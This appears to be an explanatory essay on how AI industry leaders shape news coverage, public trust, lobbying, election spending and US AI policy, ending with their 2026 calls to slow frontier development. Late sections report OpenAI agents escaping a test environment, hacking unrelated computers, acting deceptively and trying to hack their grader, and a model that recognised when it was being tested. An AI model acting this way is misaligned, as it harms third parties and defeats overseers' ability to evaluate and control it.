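British journalists were already treating AI largely as a business story in 2018. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other initiatives from industry, and 12% mentioned Musk, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*. A third of the sources came from industry, about twice as many as from universities. Brennen and colleagues concluded that reporters frequently amplified companies' self-interested claims about AI.

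Many of the academics in the news had ties to industry too. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a 2019 follow-up, counted how often major news outlets had mentioned each of the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% affiliated with companies received 65% of the mentions but only 18% of the academic citations. More than half of the specialists had never appeared in the news.

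Company press offices may have made these researchers famous, or companies may have hired researchers who were already famous. Journalists' habits also play a part. Those who spoke to the Reuters Institute said they went back to people who could reliably supply a good quote before a deadline, and some admitted taking quotes from other outlets' articles. In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, newcomers similarly choose whom to learn from by looking at whom others already follow.

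The industry was even more prominent in The New York Times after the release of ChatGPT. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of its AI articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. So did 61% of the people mentioned, while 3.5% came from civil society organizations. Reporters tended to call people from industry "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". The sample covers only one newspaper over three months, and Barakat does not say how many articles it includes.

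*OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), by Carma, a company that sells media monitoring, is a larger count, covering 12,000 articles from 2025 in 500 leading outlets across 37 markets. Sam Altman (33%) and Musk (27%) together received 60% of the coverage of AI leaders. Jensen Huang of Nvidia received 13%, Mark Zuckerberg 9%, Satya Nadella of Microsoft 5% and Amodei 4%. Chief executives made up 43% of the leading groups of commentators.

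We cannot tell from these studies whether the industry's share of the news has grown, because they measured different things in different outlets. A high share is not always a sign of bias. A reporter who writes about a new AI model has to mention the company that made it, and some of the attention is unwelcome, as when Musk and Altman fought in public over OpenAI.

Not everyone in these counts opposes slowing AI. Musk, for example, signed the 2023 pause letter. The studies show that people from industry have far more opportunities than others to speak about AI, but do not measure how often they use those opportunities to argue against a slowdown.

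### What AI executives write

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analysed 14 texts that members of what he calls the "AI executive elite" published between 2017 and 2025. The doctrine in his title is an excessive trust in technology's power to solve complicated social problems. It combines four habits of thought that earlier critics had described, including what Morozov calls solutionism and an almost religious confidence in technology.

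Pérez-Urbina went through each text and labelled sentences that supported or opposed the doctrine. His example of a supporting sentence is a prediction that technology will bring prosperity to all mankind, which receives one label for treating technology as the source of progress and another for promising a utopia. He also labelled the ways in which writers responded to worries about AI. He then calculated two scores for each text:

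adherence = support − opposition

balance = the smaller of the two, as a percentage of the larger

If a text scores 30 for support and 10 for opposition, its adherence is 20 and its balance is 33%. High adherence with low balance means the writer is making a one-sided case for technology, while adherence near zero with high balance means the writer is arguing both sides.

Pérez-Urbina found a wide range of views, which is evidence against a single Silicon Valley ideology. After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, the texts generally became more favourable to the doctrine but also differed more from one another. Writers often both promised a wonderful future and claimed that progress was inevitable. Many admitted that AI had risks, then proposed more technology as the remedy.

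With only 14 texts, a different selection could have given different results. The method also cannot show that anyone's trust in technology is excessive. A sentence predicting that AI will cure cancer counts as support for the doctrine whether or not AI ever does. And a technical remedy is sometimes the right one, as when engineers fix a security flaw with better software. Pérez-Urbina treats the scores as rough guides to the texts, not as measures of what the writers believe, and makes no claim about how the texts affect readers.

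### Do people trust tech leaders?

In November 2026, 33% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had confidence in tech leaders, the lowest share for any group in the survey. In an earlier Pew survey, 77% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists.

Neither figure directly measures whether people believe tech leaders. Pew's standing question is about confidence in a group "to act in the best interests of the public" (Pew Research Center, 2026). Someone might think Altman cares mainly about OpenAI and still believe him when he says AI will soon do most office work. YouGov's 13 November question about the heads of major AI companies, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), is broader still, because a person can be trustworthy in general and mistaken about AI.

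The public relations company Edelman came closer to measuring belief when it asked whom people trusted to tell the truth about AI. Fortune (2025) reports that, on average, people were twice as likely to trust "someone like me" as they were to trust a chief executive or a government leader. A simple theory of prestige would predict the opposite. People may well copy the successful when they want to succeed themselves, but be more careful when the successful person has something to sell.

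Two polls from 2026 asked about individual executives. CNBC and Generation Lab polled 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, and for every executive listed, a majority said they did not trust that person to act responsibly on AI, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports each executive's net rating from a survey of 1,566 registered voters, which is the share with a positive view minus the share with a negative one.

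| Executive | Young Americans who distrust him on AI | Net rating among voters |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 65% | −3 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | about 76% | −33 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | about 70% | −51 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | about 70% | −66 |

Amodei did better than Altman among voters but worse among young people, even though he is better known for warning about AI. The wording of the poll of young people may explain part of this. The shares who trusted and distrusted Nadella add up to 100%, so people who had barely heard of an executive apparently still had to choose. A good deal of the distrust of little-known executives may therefore reflect unfamiliarity. Fame has not made these men popular. Altman received about eight times as much coverage as Amodei in 2025 but had a lower rating among voters the following spring.

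In August 2026 Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes that go back decades, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). He doubted that any publicity campaign could change that view but thought actually curing cancer might.

### Does trust in AI companies reduce support for slowing AI?

People who trust AI companies are less likely to want a slowdown. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 1,099 American adults from the summer of 2023. Three questions measured trust in the companies, including one on whether developers put safety before profits. Three others, about public campaigns and government regulation, measured support for slowing AI on a scale from 1 to 7.

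Bullock and colleagues compared people who were alike in age, income, politics and several other respects, and had the same trust in government and in AI itself. For each standard deviation of extra trust in the companies, support for slowing AI was 0.27 standard deviations lower, or about 0.4 points on the scale. When the people compared also saw the same amount of risk in AI, the difference fell by about half, to 0.14 standard deviations.

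The smaller figure, 0.14, may understate or overstate the influence of trust. People who trust the companies may believe their assurances and therefore see less danger, and 0.14 leaves out this part of trust's influence. But people may instead trust the companies because they already think AI is safe, in which case even 0.14 could be too high. The survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities because everyone answered all the questions at about the same time.

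Part of the connection also comes from how one question measured trust. Bullock and colleagues counted people as trusting the companies if they thought that an AI's creators could control all its current and future versions. Someone who believes this has little reason to want a slowdown, even if they doubt the companies' honesty. Perceived risk was a much stronger predictor than trust in the companies, at 0.49 standard deviations.

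Trust in tech leaders may affect people's views on AI differently than it did in 2023. When a tech leader argues for slower AI development, people who trust that leader might become more willing to support it. For now, too few Americans trust tech leaders for trust to explain much of public opinion as a whole, but it may explain why a minority are comfortable with the current pace.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

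A survey alone cannot separate the influence of a speaker from that of the message, because people choose whom to listen to. Researchers can separate them by giving randomly chosen people the same message from different speakers. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed an experiment of this kind within a representative American survey. They randomly varied the content of a news message about AI and its source cue, which is the information about who delivered it. The messages were about racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of language models, and the outcome was support for AI regulation.

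In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a similar experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read a message saying that AI saves energy, others read one saying that it consumes enormous amounts, and a control group read nothing. The message came from either a scientist or a journalist. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group's average rating was 8.5, and the table shows how much each message shifted the average.

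| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

People's answers depended heavily on the message and hardly at all on who delivered it. Reading about the harm also raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points, on a scale of the same length. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the speaker affected only one, people's interest in buying a fridge with AI in it.

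However, the two speakers were not very different. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so participants could reasonably give both the same weight. Unlike an AI executive, neither had an obvious interest in the answer. Participants also gave their ratings right after reading, so the effect of the messages may have faded later.

Other experiments suggest that the speaker often matters little. In one described by Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, researchers told more than 1,500 Americans that messages about public policy came from an AI or from a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages moved opinion by almost ten percentage points on average regardless of the label.

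Political leaders can have more influence, under certain conditions. In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) played people speeches for and against immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and compared their effect with that of an actor's recordings of the same words. Hearing the words from the president added to their effect only when the message was unexpected and the listeners supported his party. If the same holds for tech leaders, which nobody has yet tested, one who unexpectedly calls for a slowdown would mainly influence people who already see him as on their side, such as his employees, investors and other techno-optimists.

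A speaker may also gain credibility by arguing against his own interest. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less. Warnings about AI from people who sell it might gain credibility in the same way, unless listeners suspect that the warnings are meant to advertise the product or keep out competitors.

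The research company Engagious tested such warnings on American focus groups in the summer of 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. The first script, used in late July, cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

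Before the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

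This fits the other experiments, in which the content of a message mattered more than the speaker, but it is weak evidence. Focus groups are small and do not represent the country. Engagious also made other changes to the script between rounds, replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanizing, and acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes might have helped.

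Engagious also tested a techno-optimistic script, but participants did not believe many of its promises about health, longer lives, food and economic growth, and they doubted that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for children. The company was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and it described the arguments in this script as weak. A more careful version, with evidence from medical trials, might have been more convincing.

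### Influence without trust

Tech leaders can influence a debate without changing anyone's mind, by affecting which subjects people discuss. Political scientists call this setting the agenda. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, 2018) presents the best evidence that the news can do this, an experiment by Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White. They persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects, such as immigration or jobs, in weeks that the researchers chose at random.

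The researchers then counted posts on Twitter because they wanted to study people who discuss politics in public, according to Harvard Magazine's *How news outlets have the power to change conversation*. Over the following week, the articles produced extra posts about the subject equal to about 63% of a normal day's total. If a few small outlets can prompt this much discussion, executives who appear constantly in the largest ones probably can too, although the experiment was not about AI or who appears in the news.

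Tech leaders may have drawn attention to the pace of AI in 2026 without changing many opinions about it. When several company leaders called for slower development in September, most Americans followed the news, but the share who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same afterwards as in February. The polls were worded differently, so they could have missed a modest change, but they show no sign that the leaders persuaded many people who had been content with the pace.

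*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides et al., 2025) compared the views of 330 American adults with interviews with the 100 people on *Time*'s 2023 list of influential figures in AI. The public worried most about losing control of AI and saw few benefits, while the people on the list saw many benefits and talked more about regulation. Academics' views were closer to the public's than billionaires' views were.

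Moreira and colleagues suspect that influential people talk about regulation to distract from their wish to make money from AI. Their comparison cannot show this, and fewer than a third of the people on the list came from industry. The comparison does suggest that people can hear a lot from prominent figures without sharing their hopes.

Setting the agenda may matter most for the choice between policies. Whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, participants in the Engagious groups supported six specific measures, including government safety tests and a way to switch off AI in a crisis. Most people never hear such a list. An executive whom the public distrusts can still make a measure less likely to pass by keeping reporters and politicians talking about something else, such as the race with China.

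## How do tech leaders turn wealth and access into policy?

Tech leaders can shape policy without the public's trust if they have access to policymakers. Some have taken posts in government, the large companies employ lobbyists, and in 2026 supporters and opponents of AI regulation each spent tens of millions of dollars on elections to Congress. But a policy that suits the industry isn't necessarily the result of its influence. A president who dislikes regulation will tend to appoint advisers who agree with him, and he might have adopted the same policies without them.

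### An investor in the White House

In December 2024 Donald Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, to advise him on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks shared primary responsibility for the government's July 2025 AI Action Plan with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, according to the National Law Review. The plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", MeriTalk reports, and it recommends keeping federal AI funding from states with burdensome AI rules. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) credits Krishnan, a former a16z partner, with helping to shape the plan.

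Sacks kept a large financial interest in the industry while he advised on it. He sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The White House gave him ethics waivers that allowed this. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics, called the waivers a "sham" and said they lacked any rigorous, objective analysis. Sacks replied that the job had cost him money because he gave up stakes worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers.

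The investments gave Sacks a motive, but they don't show that he would have given different advice without them. It is also unclear how much his advice changed policy. Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal President Biden's order on AI safety, five months before Trump appointed Sacks.

### The campaign against state laws

Sacks's influence is easier to see in the effort to override state AI laws. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so the states have written most of the rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to an industry group's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most state AI laws cover matters such as faked images and disclosure, and would hardly slow AI down. A few, including laws in California and New York, impose safety duties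 on companies that build frontier models.

Supporters of the industry first tried to stop state AI laws through Congress by putting a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. OpenAI, Google and a16z then lobbied for months for a presidential order instead, Michigan Public reports. The White House shelved the idea the first few times Sacks proposed it, but Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. This suggests that continued access to the White House mattered, although Trump could also have been waiting for Congress to act.

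*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, requires the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also requires the commerce secretary to list states' "onerous" AI laws, and it denies those states some of their federal broadband money. Officials must consult Sacks at almost every step. He and Kratsios must also draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety or data centres.

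Andreessen defended the idea by calling a patchwork of 50 state laws "a startup killer". Following 50 laws is harder for a small company than following one, but this is an argument for a single national law, which could be stricter than any state's.

A presidential order cannot repeal a state law, and a year later Congress had still not passed a law to back the administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the administration did pressure states. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, while Musk's company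 xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one. Colorado is a less convincing example of the effect of pressure, because its governor had doubts about the law from the day he signed it in 2024.

Sacks left his post in March 2026, when he reached the limit of 130 working days a year for temporary officials. He became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers and said he would keep promoting Trump's AI policy, according to Reuters' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as Trump's top adviser on AI. He told the network that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

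### Lobbying and expertise

To find out how industry influences American AI policy, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts for a study published in 2024. They asked what would count as regulatory capture, which companies were trying to achieve it and how. The experts worried mostly that capture would leave the country with weak rules or none, or with rules that served some goals and neglected others. The table shows the channels of influence they mentioned most.

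| Channel | What it involves | Experts who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct appeals to officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research, for instance by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn about the technology | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to people they admire | 7 |
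| Media capture | Influencing what journalists report | 7 |

These numbers show how often the experts named each channel, which may differ from how well it works. The group was small, with 17 experts, and critics of the industry may be more willing than others to discuss its influence. Still, the experts named agenda-setting more often than ordinary lobbying, and several named status, which fits the idea that successful people win attention beyond their own field.

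Companies also have influence because officials need their help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to the people who know most about AI, many of whom work for dominant companies with a stake in the answer. The paper treats this as a reason to be wary of new AI laws, since the largest companies may end up shaping them, whereas Wei's experts mainly feared too little regulation. The same company can oppose a law and then help write it if it looks likely to pass.

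Trade groups give officials numbers as well as explanations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity. Many legislators' offices lack both the time and the training to check such an estimate.

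In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying the federal government, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on and don't show what each company asked for. OpenAI lobbied for the order against state laws, while Anthropic had opposed the moratorium in the Senate.

Researchers have better evidence on whose requests officials grant. Jason and Susan Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses asked for, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. This doesn't necessarily mean the agencies were biased, because businesses may have sent more useful comments.

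A chief executive who knows the president can skip these procedures. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months for permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips in China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By the following May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, though none had shipped. This looks more like real influence than the Action Plan does, because the administration loosened Biden-era limits on chip sales even though it insisted that the United States had to beat China. Huang argues that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei.

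### Two networks and one primary

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 and supports light national AI regulation that would override state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors.

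Leading the Future copied a method that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that a group using this method builds an enormous fund, spends some of it to punish candidates who favour regulation, and supports friendly candidates in both parties.

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded a rival network, Public First, which favours stricter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave about half of the $80 million that the nonprofit Public First Action had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge reports that Anthropic forbade spending its money on elections, although such a gift can free other donations for election spending.

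The table gives the main results, as a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit tells them.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million for |

Stan puts all spending by AI super PACs at $79 million, compared with $117 million in the table. One reason is probably that the lower figure covers only spending for or against particular candidates, which super PACs have to report to the Federal Election Commission. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and about $10 million on the general election. That leaves almost $17 million of its $54 million for other expenses, such as general advertising and staff.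 Public First's total is its own figure, and it passed some money to other committees.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future made him its first target when he ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Opponents of regulation could claim a victory when Bores lost in June 2026, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and supports a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

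The attack may have helped Bores. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, noted that he was far from the lead when the attack began, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits. Public First also spent almost twice as much for him as its rival spent against him. Nobody can tell from one race how he would have done if neither network had spent money on it.

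The fight cost Leading the Future donations. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only prominent Democrat among the network's named donors, said in October that he would not give again. That same month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What happened in November

The Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Both networks had largely withdrawn from competitive races by election day. A few days before the vote, Sledge found that AI super PACs had devoted only 5% of their direct spending to contested races in the general election.

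South Carolina was the main exception. Committees linked to Leading the Future backed Darline Graham, a Republican senator in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. NDTV Profit puts the spending on Graham at $4.1 million, while *Dems made Big Tech a foil* puts it at $4.8 million. The higher figure includes spending by Building the Future, a new super PAC that joined the race in its final weeks. The lower figure may omit some of that spending.

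The most widely quoted assessment of the industry's political spending is *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), by Molly White, a writer who tracks political spending by technology companies. White counted twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election. Crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of them, spending $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones.

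These figures mostly reflect cryptocurrency money. More than $64 million of the money spent in lost races was crypto money for one Senate race in Ohio. Going by White's descriptions, AI groups spent about $7 million in the nine lost races, and more than half of that went to Graham. White also counts money from both sides of the argument over AI regulation. One of the wins was Manny Rutinel's in Colorado. He wrote the state's original AI law and had Public First's support, so, as White points out, Leading the Future would hardly call his win a victory.

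Voters were unhappy with AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports, and 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The second question combined AI with data centres, which people oppose for local reasons such as noise and electricity bills. People also tend to call a subject important when a pollster names it. The answers are weak evidence that AI decided many races, and they don't show how many voters want to slow AI down.

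### Why win rates do not measure influence

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but the gap tells us little about which had more influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates who were almost certain to win anyway. To find the effect of its money, we would have to subtract the victories it would have had without spending anything:

extra wins = *W* − Σ *p*ᵢ

Here *W* is the number of candidates who won and *p*ᵢ is each candidate's chance of winning without the group's help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of the 48 candidates had a 97.5% chance and the other eight had a 25% chance. The group could then expect 39 + 2 = 41 wins without spending anything, so its record would not be evidence of influence.

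We can learn equally little from the defeats. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, but 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans everywhere. Graham might have lost by more without the money, or by less if Andrews couldn't have attacked her over it.

Money probably has more effect in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and cannot choose by party. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary also decides who goes to Congress. White found in *Election results* that crypto and AI super PACs got the primary result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats. But groups also back likely winners in primaries, so this figure has the same weakness as the win rates.

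A super PAC can also influence lawmakers it never advertises against. A legislator thinking of sponsoring a safety bill may remember the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores and decide to work on something else, an effect that would not be visible in election results. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, believes such intimidation was the purpose of the campaign.

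So far there is little sign that the AI industry's political spending has worked. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill that the White House opposed, attacked AI money in his campaign and beat a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. But these examples may understate the effect of the spending, because people rarely hear about politicians who quietly drop a bill.

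Political donations seem to secure meetings with officials more reliably than they change votes. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an activist group that was asking 191 congressional offices for meetings, and randomly chose which offices would learn that the attendees were donors. Those offices were three to four times as likely to send a senior official. An earlier review of about 40 studies by Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues found that in most of them, donations had no clear effect on how members voted.

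A good test of whether the networks' money changes lawmakers' positions on AI would compare lawmakers who had similar views and voters before 2026, only some of whom received the networks' support. If those whom Leading the Future supported later favoured weaker AI bills than the others did, the money probably made a difference. The same test should apply to Public First. One of the candidates it helped most, Valerie Foushee, co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI.

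The two networks offered voters a narrow choice. NDTV Profit describes both as promoters of AI. They disagreed about how strictly to regulate the industry, but neither campaigned for a pause.

### The limits of their power

Opponents of regulation have an advantage in Congress because stopping a law is much easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a group that persuades 41 senators can block a law that slows AI, even if most voters want it. With 56 seats, the Democrats will still need at least four Republicans to pass such a law, a point Leading the Future's spokesman also made after the election.

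The same rule protects state laws from the industry, which needs an act of Congress to override them reliably. The main bill before the House, the Frontier Act, originally barred states from adding their own requirements for AI developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November 2026 Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. State governments can also resist the industry, as Connecticut's governor did in 2026 when he signed a broad AI law that the technology companies' trade association had asked him to veto.

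Tech leaders cannot always count on their friends in the White House either. In June 2026, three months before it rejected the company leaders' call for slower development, the administration held back two of the world's most advanced models. The Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw them, as Lawfare described in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July.

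Anthropic was an easy target because Sacks had publicly accused it of spreading fear to win favourable rules. But OpenAI, whose president had helped fund Leading the Future, also limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both cases concerned the release of finished models, and neither company had to stop training new ones.

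## What happened when AI company leaders called for slower development?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking AI companies, including his own, to improve their models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within two days, and President Trump rejected the idea within three. The episode is a useful test of how much status helps an argument persuade people, because famous and well-informed people were asking for something that looked bad for their own businesses.

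In July, before these leaders made their calls, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories wanted the world to be able to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi called the letter the most important open letter in years.

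### Amodei's case

In arguing for a slowdown, Amodei said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason is the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the group tried to hack the program grading it. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can misbehave together, but weaker evidence for his timetable,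 which depends on how fast AI improves.

Amodei knows the argument that people will die if AI is delayed. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He thinks slowing down in 2023, when models were much weaker, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A sceptic could add that a slowdown had also become more convenient for Anthropic, which was behind OpenAI in 2023 and ahead of it by 2026.

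He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because competition law may forbid such agreements.
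3. **Coordination with China.** The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Anthropic's only immediate commitment was to admit evaluators. This would not slow AI by itself, but it was meant to let outsiders confirm that a company was keeping any later promise to slow down.

### What the other executives promised

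Support was broad, but the executives endorsed different things. The table gives their replies as reported in The Indian Express and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

| Executive | Reply | What he committed to | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to pace the frontier | Evaluators with employee-like access | Saw no need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law |
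| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific | Thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new abilities from the public |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct | Nothing new; pointed to his company's earlier proposal for an industry standards body | The details needed work |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Backed independent auditors | A code of conduct for Microsoft's own models | Wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster and no small group to control it |

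None of the leaders who called for slower development named a model that would be delayed as a result, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models that month. Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it is easy to say you want to pace frontier AI development while nobody knows what this means in practice, and much harder to defend a particular way of doing it.

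Musk's version would not address Amodei's main worry, because a company that keeps a powerful model from the public can still use it to build the next one.

Before the essay appeared, OpenAI had done more than most companies. It had paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests on its new model, GPT-6 Astra. But about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026).

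### Why others objected

David Sacks told the companies to stop pretending their motives were "purely altruistic". Vice President JD Vance said companies begging for regulation seemed to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". A few days before the essay, Jensen Huang had similarly accused AI companies of stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products.

These suspicions are reasonable, but they also apply to Huang, who sells the chips that a slowdown might make less necessary, and to Sacks, who has long invested in technology.

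Sacks also argued that, whatever their motives, companies that think superintelligence is too dangerous to build can agree not to build it, and that demanding new laws first looks like blackmail. The usual answer is that a company that stops alone loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 safety rules that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. But as Altman acknowledged, one company can legally admit evaluators, run more tests and delay a model by itself. Sacks was right that the companies could do more without new laws, though probably not enough to slow the whole industry.

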